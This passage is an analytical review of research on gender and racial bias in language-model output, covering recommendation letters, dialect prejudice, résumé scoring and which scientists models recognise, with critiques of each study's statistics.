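A chatbot usually adds details that the user did not supply, and these can introduce a bias that the supplied facts lacked. Suppose a man and a woman have the same biography and each gets a letter of 20 sentences. In each letter, ten sentences repeat the biography, and six of those are agentic. The model invents the other ten. If six of the invented sentences are agentic for the man but only four for the woman, his letter is 60% agentic and hers is 50%.

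Wan and colleagues call this hallucination bias, after the usual term for content that a model makes up. In one pair of ChatGPT's letters about a comedian, the invented part of the woman's letter called her "a joy to work with", while the man's praised his "natural comedic talent". To look for a general pattern, the researchers used a separate model to check whether each sentence followed from the biography, and counted those that didn't as invented. They then compared the invented sentences with the whole letters.

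They report that ChatGPT's invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letters for women, and more formal and positive for men. From this and similar results for Alpaca, they conclude that invention spreads and even amplifies bias. But they tested only whether the invented sentences scored lower for women and higher for men. For agency in men's letters, the one-sided test gave a *p*-value of 1.00, which means a clear difference in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's invented sentences were therefore less agentic for men too.

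The other *p*-values follow the same pattern. On all three measures, in both models, invented sentences differed from the whole letters in the same direction for women and men. The results show that invented praise has a different style from facts, but not that it widens the gender gap. A better test would compare the gender gap in the invented sentences with the gap in those based on the biography. It should also treat opinions separately, because a biography can't confirm that someone is a joy to work with.

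### Two hundred names

To avoid relying on one name per gender, Kaplan and colleagues had research assistants request letters from ChatGPT, again GPT-3.5, for the 100 most popular men's names and the 100 most popular women's names in the United States over the previous century. Each letter came from a new session. The six prompts gave only the candidate's name and the purpose of the letter. Another 200 letters for Mary and James brought the total to 1,400.

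The researchers counted words from fixed lists. The table shows which gender's letters had significantly more words of each kind:

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | No difference | No difference |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference |
| Early career award | Men | No difference |
| Award for an outstanding biological scientist | Women | Women |
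| Kind colleague award | Men | Women |
| Award for a hardworking and compassionate colleague | Women | Women |

Whenever the use of communal words differed by gender, women's letters had more of them. But women's letters had fewer agentic words than men's for the two short award prompts and more for the two long ones. Words about other people, such as "family" and "friend", were more common in women's letters for five of the six prompts. On this evidence, ChatGPT's letters reflected the stereotype of women as warm more consistently than the stereotype of men as leaders.

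The results also depended on the choice of names. For the early career award, the letters for 100 women's names had fewer agentic words than those for 100 men's names, but the letters for Mary had more than those for James. A test with one name per gender can therefore give the opposite result from a test with many.

### Gender and race together

Wan and Chang studied race as well as gender. They had ChatGPT (still GPT-3.5), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write letters, biographies and reviews of professors, using 5,400 prompts that stated each person's race and gender. Their new classifier correctly labelled 92% of test sentences as agentic or communal, while matching words against lists got only 47% right. This is a reason for caution about studies that count words.

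The table shows the percentage of agentic sentences about men and women. The human biographies and reviews came from existing collections.

| Writer | Biographies: men / women | Professor reviews: men / women | Letters: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.9 / 63.8 | 78.8 / 77.8 | – |
| ChatGPT | 42.5 / 38.3 | 36.1 / 32.8 | 57.9 / 53.3 |
| Mistral | 57.9 / 52.5 | 43.6 / 39.5 | 53.1 / 47.7 |
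| Llama 3 | 56.2 / 52.0 | 41.4 / 35.7 | 60.2 / 55.5 |

Men got more agentic language in every case. Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than people, but their figures support this only for professor reviews. In biographies, the human gap of 5.1 percentage points was larger than ChatGPT's and Llama's and only slightly smaller than Mistral's. They had no human-written letters because they couldn't find a large public collection, so they used the earlier letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca instead.

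The human biographies are also weak evidence about Wikipedia. Wan and Chang say the collection, Bias in Bios, came from Wikipedia, but Wan and colleagues said in 2023 that it came from Common Crawl. The people in it also had different careers, so some of the gap may reflect what they did rather than how someone described them. For example, 60% of sentences about male pastors were agentic, compared with 44% for female pastors, while for painters the figures were 76% for men and 85% for women.

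In letters, all three models used the most agentic language for White people and the least for Black people. These are the percentages of agentic sentences for four of the eight groups:

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59.9 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 52.3 |
| Mistral | 54.6 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 | 62.9 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 52.7 |

Black women had the lowest percentage of agentic language of any group in letters by ChatGPT and Llama 3. In Mistral's letters, the percentage for Hispanic women was slightly lower, at 46.3%. The order of the groups also depended on the type of text. In biographies by ChatGPT and Llama 3, Asian people got the most agentic language.

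Wan and Chang stress that bias is worst where gender and race combine. In ChatGPT's letters, White women were 4.8 points below White men, Black men were 3.1 points below, and Black women were 7.5 points below. The first two gaps add up to 7.9 points, so there is no sign of an extra penalty for being both Black and a woman. Black women's disadvantage is still larger than a test of gender or race alone would find.

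### Tests of newer models

Mao and colleagues tested GPT-5 in October 2025. They wrote 30 descriptions of a medical student's relationship with the letter writer and used each to request one letter for "Hannah" and one for "Eric". They counted agentic and communal words using the lists from Kaplan and colleagues' study, and found practically no difference between the two candidates. Letters for either candidate had an average of six or seven agentic words and two or three communal ones.

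Three of the 30 other comparisons, counting both of these lists, showed a possible small difference. Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "can", and words about communication. But at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 comparisons, and none of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for this. When the researchers repeated the test with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, those three differences disappeared and a new one appeared, with more words about helping others in the women's letters.

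The gap may have shrunk since GPT-3.5, but Mao and colleagues' study can't establish that. With 30 pairs, it could reliably detect only medium or large differences. Even for GPT-3.5, the same agentic word list had favoured men for some prompts and women for others. A better comparison would apply a sentence classifier to letters by both models, using the same prompts and many names.

Related tests also gave mixed results. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by several model families. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model given a neutral prompt wrote career essays in a masculine style for everyone, so the essays about women and men had almost equally agentic language. When the prompt was deliberately biased, 93.5% of the essays about women recommended stereotypically female jobs.

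The direction of bias can reverse when a model judges candidates instead of describing them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes experiments in which models rated women and people of color more favourably than White men with identical qualifications. A model could therefore rate a woman highly and still write her a less agentic letter.

### Instructions and rewriting

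Wan and Chang tried two remedies. One was an instruction in the prompt not to use more agentic language for one gender or race than for another. The other was selective rewriting, in which the classifier finds communal sentences and the model rewrites them to sound more agentic.

Their bias score starts with each group's percentage of agentic sentences minus its percentage of communal ones. They take the variance of these figures across genders, across races and across all eight combinations, then average the three variances. A score of 0 means that all groups get equally agentic language, and doubling every difference quadruples the score. The scores for letters were:

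| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32.7 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral | 33.7 | 86.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 | 44.4 | 33.6 | 13.7 |

The instruction made bias worse in two of the three models. In ChatGPT's letters, it nearly eliminated the gender difference but almost quadrupled the score for race. Rewriting reduced the overall score for all three models' letters but increased the score for three of the six sets of biographies and reviews.

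These results come from only 96 prompts for each type of text, or about 12 for each combination of race and gender, so some of the apparent effects of the remedies may be due to chance. For example, the gender score for Mistral's professor reviews without any remedy was 0.05 in the small sample and 36.6 in the full set of 600 prompts.

Rewriting also makes everyone's text more agentic, but by different amounts. In Mistral's professor reviews, it raised the share of agentic sentences from 42% to 69% for Black men and from 38% to 51% for Black women, which widened the gap between them. It can also add claims that were not in the original. In one review, a professor who "goes out of her way" to help students became one who was "implementing effective teaching strategies". Rewriting also treats warmth as a fault, although a hospital may well want to know that a nurse is kind.

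Alexander and colleagues tried to remove gender cues from human-written letters by masking the words that best predicted gender. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 63% to 60%, so most of the weak signal remained. The masking also left sentences incomplete, which would make the letters hard for a committee to read.

A simpler approach is to withhold the candidate's gender from the model. A writer could ask for a letter about "the candidate" and add the name and pronouns afterwards. None of these studies tested this approach. It should prevent differences that depend only on a name, but mentioning a women's college or time on a men's team would still reveal the candidate's gender.

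### Looking for the source in the training text

None of these studies traced a letter's wording to the model's training text. Kaplan and colleagues expected ChatGPT to repeat stereotypes from its training text, but did not test any source separately. Mao and colleagues call ChatGPT a black box and suggest that later training may have reduced biases it learned from human text.

Real recommendation letters are usually private, so a model's training data probably contains many more templates and sample letters than real ones. The model may have learned the form of a letter from the templates and samples, and how to describe women and men from biographies, novels or news. Post-training could also have taught it the cheerful tone that chatbots use for everyone.

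Open models would let researchers test these possibilities. They could give Olmo 3's base model the opening of a letter, followed by "Kelly is a" or "Joseph is a", and measure the probability that the next word is "warm". If this probability were 2.5% for Kelly and 1% for Joseph, the odds ratio would be 0.39, close to the earlier example. Repeating this with many names and with each version saved during post-training would show when the difference appears, much as researchers did for job stereotypes.

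They could then calculate the same ratio for descriptions of women and men in the training text, separately for Wikipedia, other web pages and the post-training examples. If "warm" were equally common for both genders in Wikipedia but not in sample letters on the web, Wikipedia would be an unlikely source of the difference. Establishing the cause would require a retraining experiment like the one on Pythia's pronouns. To study the influence of old books, they could start by giving talkie-1930 and its modern twin the same unfinished letters, which requires no retraining.

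## Racial stereotypes in model output and what is known of their source

Wan and Chang stated each person's race in their prompts for recommendation letters, but most text doesn't mention people's race. Researchers can't trace race through a corpus by counting the pronouns near "nurse" or "engineer", as they did for gender, because English has no racial pronouns. Counting explicit mentions of race would also miss most people, partly because Wikipedia's editors rarely label anyone as white.

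Fewer researchers have tried to measure racial bias than gender bias. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 studied gender and 57 studied race or ethnicity, which they often treated as the same thing.

### Names and dialect as signals of race

Researchers who don't want to state a person's race usually signal it with a name or a dialect. Economists have lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names, which they first used in fictitious job applications to see how employers responded. A name can also suggest someone's age or social class, so a difference in treatment may not be entirely due to race.

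The dialect is African American English, which some researchers call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. It has its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Many but not all Black Americans use it, and some of its speakers aren't Black. A dialect test therefore shows how a model treats people who write this way, not how it treats Black people in general.

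### Jobs that GPT-2 gave to each group

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, tested a small version of GPT-2, then the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, with prompts that used either names or explicit labels. They had it complete sentences such as "The Black woman works as a" 7,000 times for each combination of gender and ethnicity. Including other prompts, they collected 396,000 completions.

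| Group | GPT-2's three most common jobs | Share of top five jobs, GPT-2 | Share of top five jobs, US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | Waitress 18%, nurse 10%, maid 7% | 44% | 21% |
| White women | Waitress 17%, nurse 11%, maid 7% | 44% | 18% |
| Black men | Security guard 8%, waiter 7%, bartender 5% | 29% | 18% |
| Asian men | Waiter 9%, security guard 7%, manager 4% | 27% | 21% |
| White men | Waiter 6%, security guard 6%, janitor 5% | 25% | 15% |

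GPT-2 gave women of every ethnicity a narrow range of jobs. Ethnicity made less difference than gender, though "prostitute" was among the top five jobs only for Black women, at 5%. Software developer was the most common job among Asian men in the United States, at 11%, but it was not among GPT-2's top five jobs for them.

Kirk and colleagues also report that GPT-2 predicted the ethnic make-up of jobs accurately, but their method makes this likely because they adjusted its output to match each group's share of the US workforce. If a group makes up 6% of all workers, then after the adjustment even a model that ignored gender and ethnicity would put the group at 6% of every job, which would be roughly right for many jobs.

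When the prompt contained only a first name from a particular continent, GPT-2 gave jobs closer to those it gave for "the man" or "the woman" with no ethnicity stated. Names therefore affected its output less than ethnicity labels did. GPT-2 is a very old model, and newer ones may get more information from a name.

### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential study of racial bias in language models. It adapts a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be".

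The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of texts, the association with AAE is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(x \mid \text{AAE text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{SAE text } i)}$$

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after an AAE tweet and 0.2% after its translation, that pair would contribute ln 1.5, or 0.41, to the average. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each dialect, since people who use different dialects may also write about different things. The two sets of results broadly agreed.

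Researchers tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) associated with African American English. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of surveys that began in 1933, in which Americans picked the adjectives they thought best described various ethnic groups. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations agreed best with the 1933 survey and less with each later one, and agreement with the 2012 survey was close to chance.

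Hofmann and colleagues then had the models make decisions about the writers:

| Decision | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death instead of life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These imaginary trials show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. The percentages don't predict what would happen in a court, because the text was the only evidence. T5 as a whole did not follow the pattern for death sentences, because its base-sized version deviated from it.

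The models associated African American English (AAE) least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across 65 jobs, the strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

The researchers tested whether the stereotypes reflected a bias against non-standard writing in general, using other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text containing random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, also produced the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

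### Whether the likeness to 1933 points to old text

Books and newspapers from the 1930s are unlikely to be the main reason that a model's stereotypes agree best with a survey from 1933. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit and removed Wikipedia's articles from the collection. T5 was trained on C4, which is also web text. Some old books are on the web, but they probably made up a small part of either collection.

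The likeness could also come from a general association between AAE and negative words. The 1933 survey had the most unfavourable adjectives of the series. If three of its top five adjectives were insults, but only one of the top five in a later survey was, a model that associated every insult with AAE would match three adjectives in the first list and one in the second, even if it had never read anything from 1933. The models' adjectives fit this explanation. They did not include the more positive stereotypes in the early surveys, such as "musical", "religious" and "loyal", but added "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive". On average, they were even less favourable than the adjectives of 1933.

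The surveys also record only what people were willing to say. Hofmann and colleagues argue that after the civil rights movement, many White Americans stopped expressing racist views openly but kept some of them. Modern text could therefore contain prejudices that no longer appear in surveys. The researchers' main example is "mock ebonics", in which people imitate African American English online to make fun of its speakers.

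Old text could still contribute to the stereotype. White novelists of the 19th century often spelled Black characters' speech phonetically, sometimes for comic effect, and a model could learn to connect such speech with foolishness. Researchers could test this directly by running the same tweets through talkie-1930 and its modern twin. If the twin associated AAE with "lazy" just as strongly, old text would not be needed to produce the stereotype.

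### African American English in training text

*Data Caricatures* examines the African American English (AAE) in 12 open corpora. A classifier identified AAE as the most likely variety of English in 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.12% of those in Dolma, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. The US population is a poor baseline for these figures, because many people who speak AAE use standard English when they write for the web.

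Filtering removes much of the small amount of African American English (AAE) in training text. C4's list of forbidden words cut the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, but removed only about 8% of all documents.

Three speakers of AAE then read texts from C4 that the classifier had selected. Even among the texts it was most confident about, only 23% had recognisable features of the dialect. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The counts above are therefore probably too high, although the classifier may also have missed some genuine examples.

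Much of the text that did have these features was a poor example of how people talk:

- The readers thought that native speakers probably hadn't written 51% of it. Most of this looked machine-made, and the rest included companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.
- They judged that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, so this figure is very uncertain.

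At least 12% of the documents that the classifier had selected from C4 also overlapped with hip hop lyrics.

Wikipedia's articles contain hardly any African American English (AAE), so they are an unlikely source of stereotypes about how its speakers write. Wikipedia could still have an indirect effect through filters that favour pages resembling it. Researchers tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to keep standard English than AAE, but two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

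These counts are fairly good evidence about the corpora. There is also good evidence that software can learn racial associations from text as a whole. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found such associations in word embeddings. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* later found that embeddings trained on very large collections of English text associate combinations of gender, race and class with jobs in ways that match US data. The cause of dialect prejudice is less certain. Hofmann and colleagues infer that it came from web text but did not retrain a model to check.

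To test whether imitations of African American English in the corpus contribute to these stereotypes, a researcher could adapt the Pythia pronoun experiment by removing the imitations and testing the retrained model on the paired tweets. The existing evidence does not isolate the effect of Wikipedia or of public-domain text on racial stereotypes in a language model's output.

### Scores for résumés

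Names matter most in hiring, where every application given to a model may have a name at the top. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real data and gave each résumé a name that signalled race and gender. The last column is based on an employer accepting every candidate who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of them.

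| Candidate | Score compared with White men | Chance of acceptance compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.30 points would result if six in every 100 candidates dropped one step, say from 80 to 75. The drop affects a candidate only if it takes their score below the employer's threshold.

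Black women had the highest scores, although adding the 0.22-point gain for being women to the 0.30-point loss for being Black would have put them 0.08 points below White men. The gap between all Black candidates and all White ones was only 0.07 points, so a test of race alone would have missed most of the penalty for Black men. In the letters Wan and Chang studied, by contrast, Black women were at the bottom in two of three models.

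The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found different results in another large test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone screening, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 selected White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. In a field experiment with 108 large US companies, the gap among human employers was 1.6 points. Of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, none significantly favoured White candidates and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by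 up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Two of those nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested.

The two studies disagree about gender in GPT-3.5, which favoured women when it gave scores but men by 1.92 points when it had to answer yes or no. A model's bias can therefore depend on how an employer uses it. The results on race are easier to reconcile because Gao and colleagues report a single racial gap for men and women together, which could hide a penalty for Black men if a model also favours Black women. Their contrast between older and newer models also depends on only one older model.

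Some hiring software uses retrieval models to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description, rather than asking a chatbot for a decision. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that these models favored White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Because these are percentages of tests rather than candidates, they show how consistent the preference was but not how large.

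### Country of origin

Nationality is easier to test than race because a prompt can state it naturally. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* ran 300,000 prompts in English, Spanish and German on five models related to Llama. In the prompts, a user asks for job ideas for a friend who has lost a job and may have to return to a country such as Colombia. The prompts covered 25 countries of origin and varied the friend's pronouns.

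Some models often suggested service jobs for people from Colombia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Basque text, suggested jobs such as project manager for Canadian men but caregiving and cleaning for Canadian women. A test that averaged over men and women could hide this difference and make Canadians look well treated. Spanish prompts produced the least bias, so an English-only test can't establish how a model behaves in other languages.

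The study found that post-trained models were less biased, but part of this improvement may come from their larger number of answers. With English prompts, the base version of Llama 3 suggested 7,837 jobs, while the post-trained version suggested 281,124. The researchers measured bias as the distance from an even distribution, and small samples look uneven by chance. If you roll a fair die 12 times, you will rarely get each number exactly twice.

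### Open and covert prejudice after post-training

A model can avoid insulting African Americans when a user asks about them but still associate negative traits with someone who writes in African American English (AAE). Hofmann and colleagues call stereotypes overt when they appear in what a model says about African Americans, and covert when they appear in its response to AAE. To see how post-training affects each kind, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on people's ratings of its answers. The table shows how favourable the main adjectives each model produced were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

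| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Prompt contains AAE but doesn't mention race | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones hardly changed. The result for covert stereotypes is imprecise because each test used only nine prompts. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a worsening of about 0.3 to an improvement of about 0.6, which still excludes an improvement as large as the one in open stereotypes. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training between the two models.

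The researchers suggest that developers removed the prejudice they knew about. Developers use filters and human ratings to target openly racist statements, but common collections of ratings don't include examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Larger models had less open prejudice but more covert prejudice, even though they processed AAE better.

Covert prejudice persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three generally rated the standard versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. When the researchers gave a model both versions at once, as might happen when ranking candidates, the gaps usually grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

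The gaps in separate ratings were largest for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated, and smallest for being determined. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a judgment about informal writing rather than a belief about the writer. The models rated the tweets, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about the people who wrote them.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting the earlier study, but that study measured something different, since its prompts were about African Americans in general and included no tweet to judge. A model may have learned to praise a group in general terms without learning to treat its members' writing fairly.

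Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated part of the 2024 study on a small scale. They had three models pick three adjectives from a list of six for the writers of 15 pairs of sentences. These are the number of times each model picked four of them:

| Adjective | Claude Haiku 4.5: SAE / AAE | Llama 3.2: SAE / AAE | Phi-4 Mini: SAE / AAE |
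|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 14 / 7 | 14 / 6 | 15 / 14 |
| Lazy | 3 / 10 | 10 / 14 | 3 / 8 |
| Stupid | 1 / 6 | 5 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| Dirty | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When choosing between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English (AAE) but split almost evenly for the others. The other two models showed little or no difference. The test used only 15 pairs of texts, and some don't match well. In one, "I am exhausted" becomes "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the dialect. Bias fell in all three models when a second model criticised each answer before it was revised.

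The résumé tests suggest that post-training affects bias based on names differently from bias based on dialect. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Like Gao and colleagues, they suspect that post-training is responsible. Fictitious résumés with Black and White names are a well-known test of discrimination, so developers may have corrected for names, and sometimes overcorrected, while overlooking dialect. This explanation remains a guess because neither team compared a base model with its own post-trained version.

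The evidence moderately supports the view that post-training reduces open prejudice more than covert prejudice. Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving Olmo 3's base model and each of its post-trained versions the paired tweets and direct questions about African Americans.

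## Whom models know about, and how they describe them

Most tests of job stories, letters and résumés use invented people. Questions about real people can expose another failure, because a model may have learned almost nothing about the person. It may then report having little information, or generate a false career. According to the University of Pittsburgh, Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article until she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018. The Wikimedia Foundation blamed thin media coverage, not a lack of achievement. A model trained on Wikipedia from before the prize would have had to learn about her from research papers and university web pages.

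### Memory and search

Wikipedia can influence an answer through the model's memory or through a web search. When a model answers from memory, it relies on what its parameters retain of an article from training. It can't reread the article, and it may retain little of a fact that occurred once among trillions of tokens. With a search, software looks for relevant pages when the user asks the question and adds passages from them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The Wikimedia Foundation blames both routes for a fall in visits to Wikipedia, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

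Wikipedia's tiny share of the training text hardly matters once a model can search, because a single article about a person can be most of what the model reads before it answers. If the person has no article, the model depends on whatever else the search engine finds.

### A hundred thousand physicists

*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recall 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, a database of more than 250 million scholarly works. The prompt identified each physicist only by name and asked for a profile covering research areas, affiliations, collaborators and major contributions. It told the model to reply "Not recognized" if it couldn't identify the person.

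The researchers checked the facts because a confident profile can be wrong. Gender and region had to match exactly, and names, collaborators and publications had to match closely. The match rate was 14.4% for Claude, 10.4% for Gemini and 3.0% for GPT-4o. The table shows the estimated chance that each model recognised a physicist, and the chance that Wikipedia covered one. The adjusted figures allow for citations, publications and career stage.

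| | Unadjusted: women / men | Adjusted: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80% / 2.79% | 1.52% / 2.34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45% / 1.27% | 0.59% / 1.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.24% / 0.83% | 0.45% / 0.69% |
| Wikipedia | 0.64% / 1.26% | 1.12% / 1.07% |

These chances are well below the match rates, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the comparison between women and men is more useful than the chances themselves. Before adjustment, Claude recognised men 3.5 times as often as women. Adjusting for citations, output and seniority reduced this to 1.5 times, so differences in these factors account for much of the gap. After adjustment, the gap was still significant for all three models, but not for Wikipedia.

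If Wikipedia is as likely to cover a woman as a man with a similar record, missing articles can't explain why models recognise women less often. The remaining gap must have another source, such as shorter articles or less coverage elsewhere on the web. The test itself may also have contributed, because a model that described a woman's research correctly but called her "he" would have failed the check on gender.

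Recognition depended heavily on citations. Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognised 71% of the men and 57% of the women. GPT-4o, Gemini and a fourth model, DeepSeek-V3, had gaps of 9 to 11 percentage points. Liu and colleagues say that the gap shrinks among such prominent scientists, which is true of the ratio between men's and women's rates, but the gap in percentage points is much larger because the models recognise hardly any obscure physicists of either sex. GPT-4o also recognised a smaller share of highly cited women than men in education, social science and health, but the margins of error overlapped in all three fields.

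The gap disappeared when the researchers reversed the question. Given a physicist's field and affiliations, the models named 26% of the women and 27% of the men. This hints that a model may have learned facts about a woman that it doesn't produce when given only her name, though the sample of women was too small to confirm this.

For regions, Wikipedia and the models had similar gaps. These are adjusted chances, by the location of the physicist's institution:

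| Region | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 3.28% | 1.64% | 1.02% | 1.63% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.09% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| Latin America | 1.21% | 0.41% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Africa | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.37% | 0.55% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.65% | 0.31% | 0.60% |

Wikipedia is therefore a more plausible source of the regional gap than of the gender gap. But region is a poor measure of race, because a Nigerian physicist at a university in Texas counts as North American.

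### Fifty-three new articles

After the same adjustments, the models were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to recognise physicists who had a Wikipedia article. Fame could explain both the article and the recognition, so Liu and colleagues looked for a natural experiment. They found 53 physicists whose articles appeared between October 2023 and April 2024, the dates they give for the end of Claude 3's and Claude 3.5's training text. They compared these physicists with similar ones, giving the closest matches more weight. They estimated that a new article raised the chance of Claude recognising a physicist by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 37), equivalent to about 14 of the 53.

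This is the most direct evidence that Wikipedia affects what a modern chatbot can say about a person, but it isn't proof. Volunteers often write an article because someone has just won a prize or died, and such events also produce news stories that end up in the training text. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the 53 the older Claude 3 already recognised, which would show whether the two groups were recognised equally often to begin with. They also give no separate estimate for women.

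### Six women without a biography

A model may fail to produce biographies even of people who have a Wikipedia article. De Cesare (2026), in *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*, asked GPT-4 three times for a biography of each of 140 eminent people. Half were women, half were Italian and the rest were French, and all had an article in the Italian or French Wikipedia. GPT-4 wrote about every man each time, but it never produced a biography of six of the women, most of them chemists or engineers. For example, it replied that no public information existed about Anna Marabini, an internationally known chemist.

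The biographies GPT-4 wrote of women were almost as long as those it wrote of men, averaging about 337 words against 349, as calculated from De Cesare's totals. Most of the difference in total text between women and men comes from GPT-4's refusals to write a biography.

De Cesare also counted how the biographies referred to their subjects. Earlier research found that writers tend to call professional men by their surname and women by their full or first name. The table gives percentages calculated from De Cesare's counts, which leave out surnames with an Italian article, as in "la Loren".

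| Form of name | Wikipedia: women / men | GPT-4: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | 61% / 27% | 51% / 32% |
| Surname only | 26% / 69% | 42% / 66% |
| First name only | 13% / 4% | 7% / 2% |

GPT-4 showed the same naming pattern as Wikipedia's editors, but less strongly. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.39 for Wikipedia and 0.26 for GPT-4. De Cesare argues that GPT-4 amplifies human bias in some respects, but this applies to the missing biographies, not the names.

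GPT-4 also used first names in different contexts for men and women. It used men's first names mostly in passages about family and childhood, but it called the astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti "Samantha" in a passage that went on to discuss her engineering degree. Some uses of first names have an explanation other than bias, because nine of the 31 uses for men were for Ettore Bugatti, whose surname is also a make of car.

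Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for gender disparities in notable persons*, asked language models who had founded companies or won Nobel Prizes and Oscars. They counted wrong names and refusals separately because a refusal, unlike a wrong name, doesn't mislead anyone about a person's life. GPT-4 had smaller gender gaps than GPT-3.5, but a gap remained in how often it declined to answer.

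### Writing from scarce sources

Web search should help a model write about people it can't describe from its training alone, provided that the web has information about them. Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, tested this before chatbots were common. Their system took a name and occupation, fetched up to 20 web pages from outside Wikipedia, and selected about 1,000 words of evidence for each section of the biography. It then wrote the sections one at a time and cited its sources.

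The researchers tried it on 1,527 women who already had articles, to compare the results with what editors had written. On average, the web pages shared 24.9% of their words with the women's articles, compared with 39.8% for a general sample of biographies. The text generated for the women was also less similar to their real articles, as measured by ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

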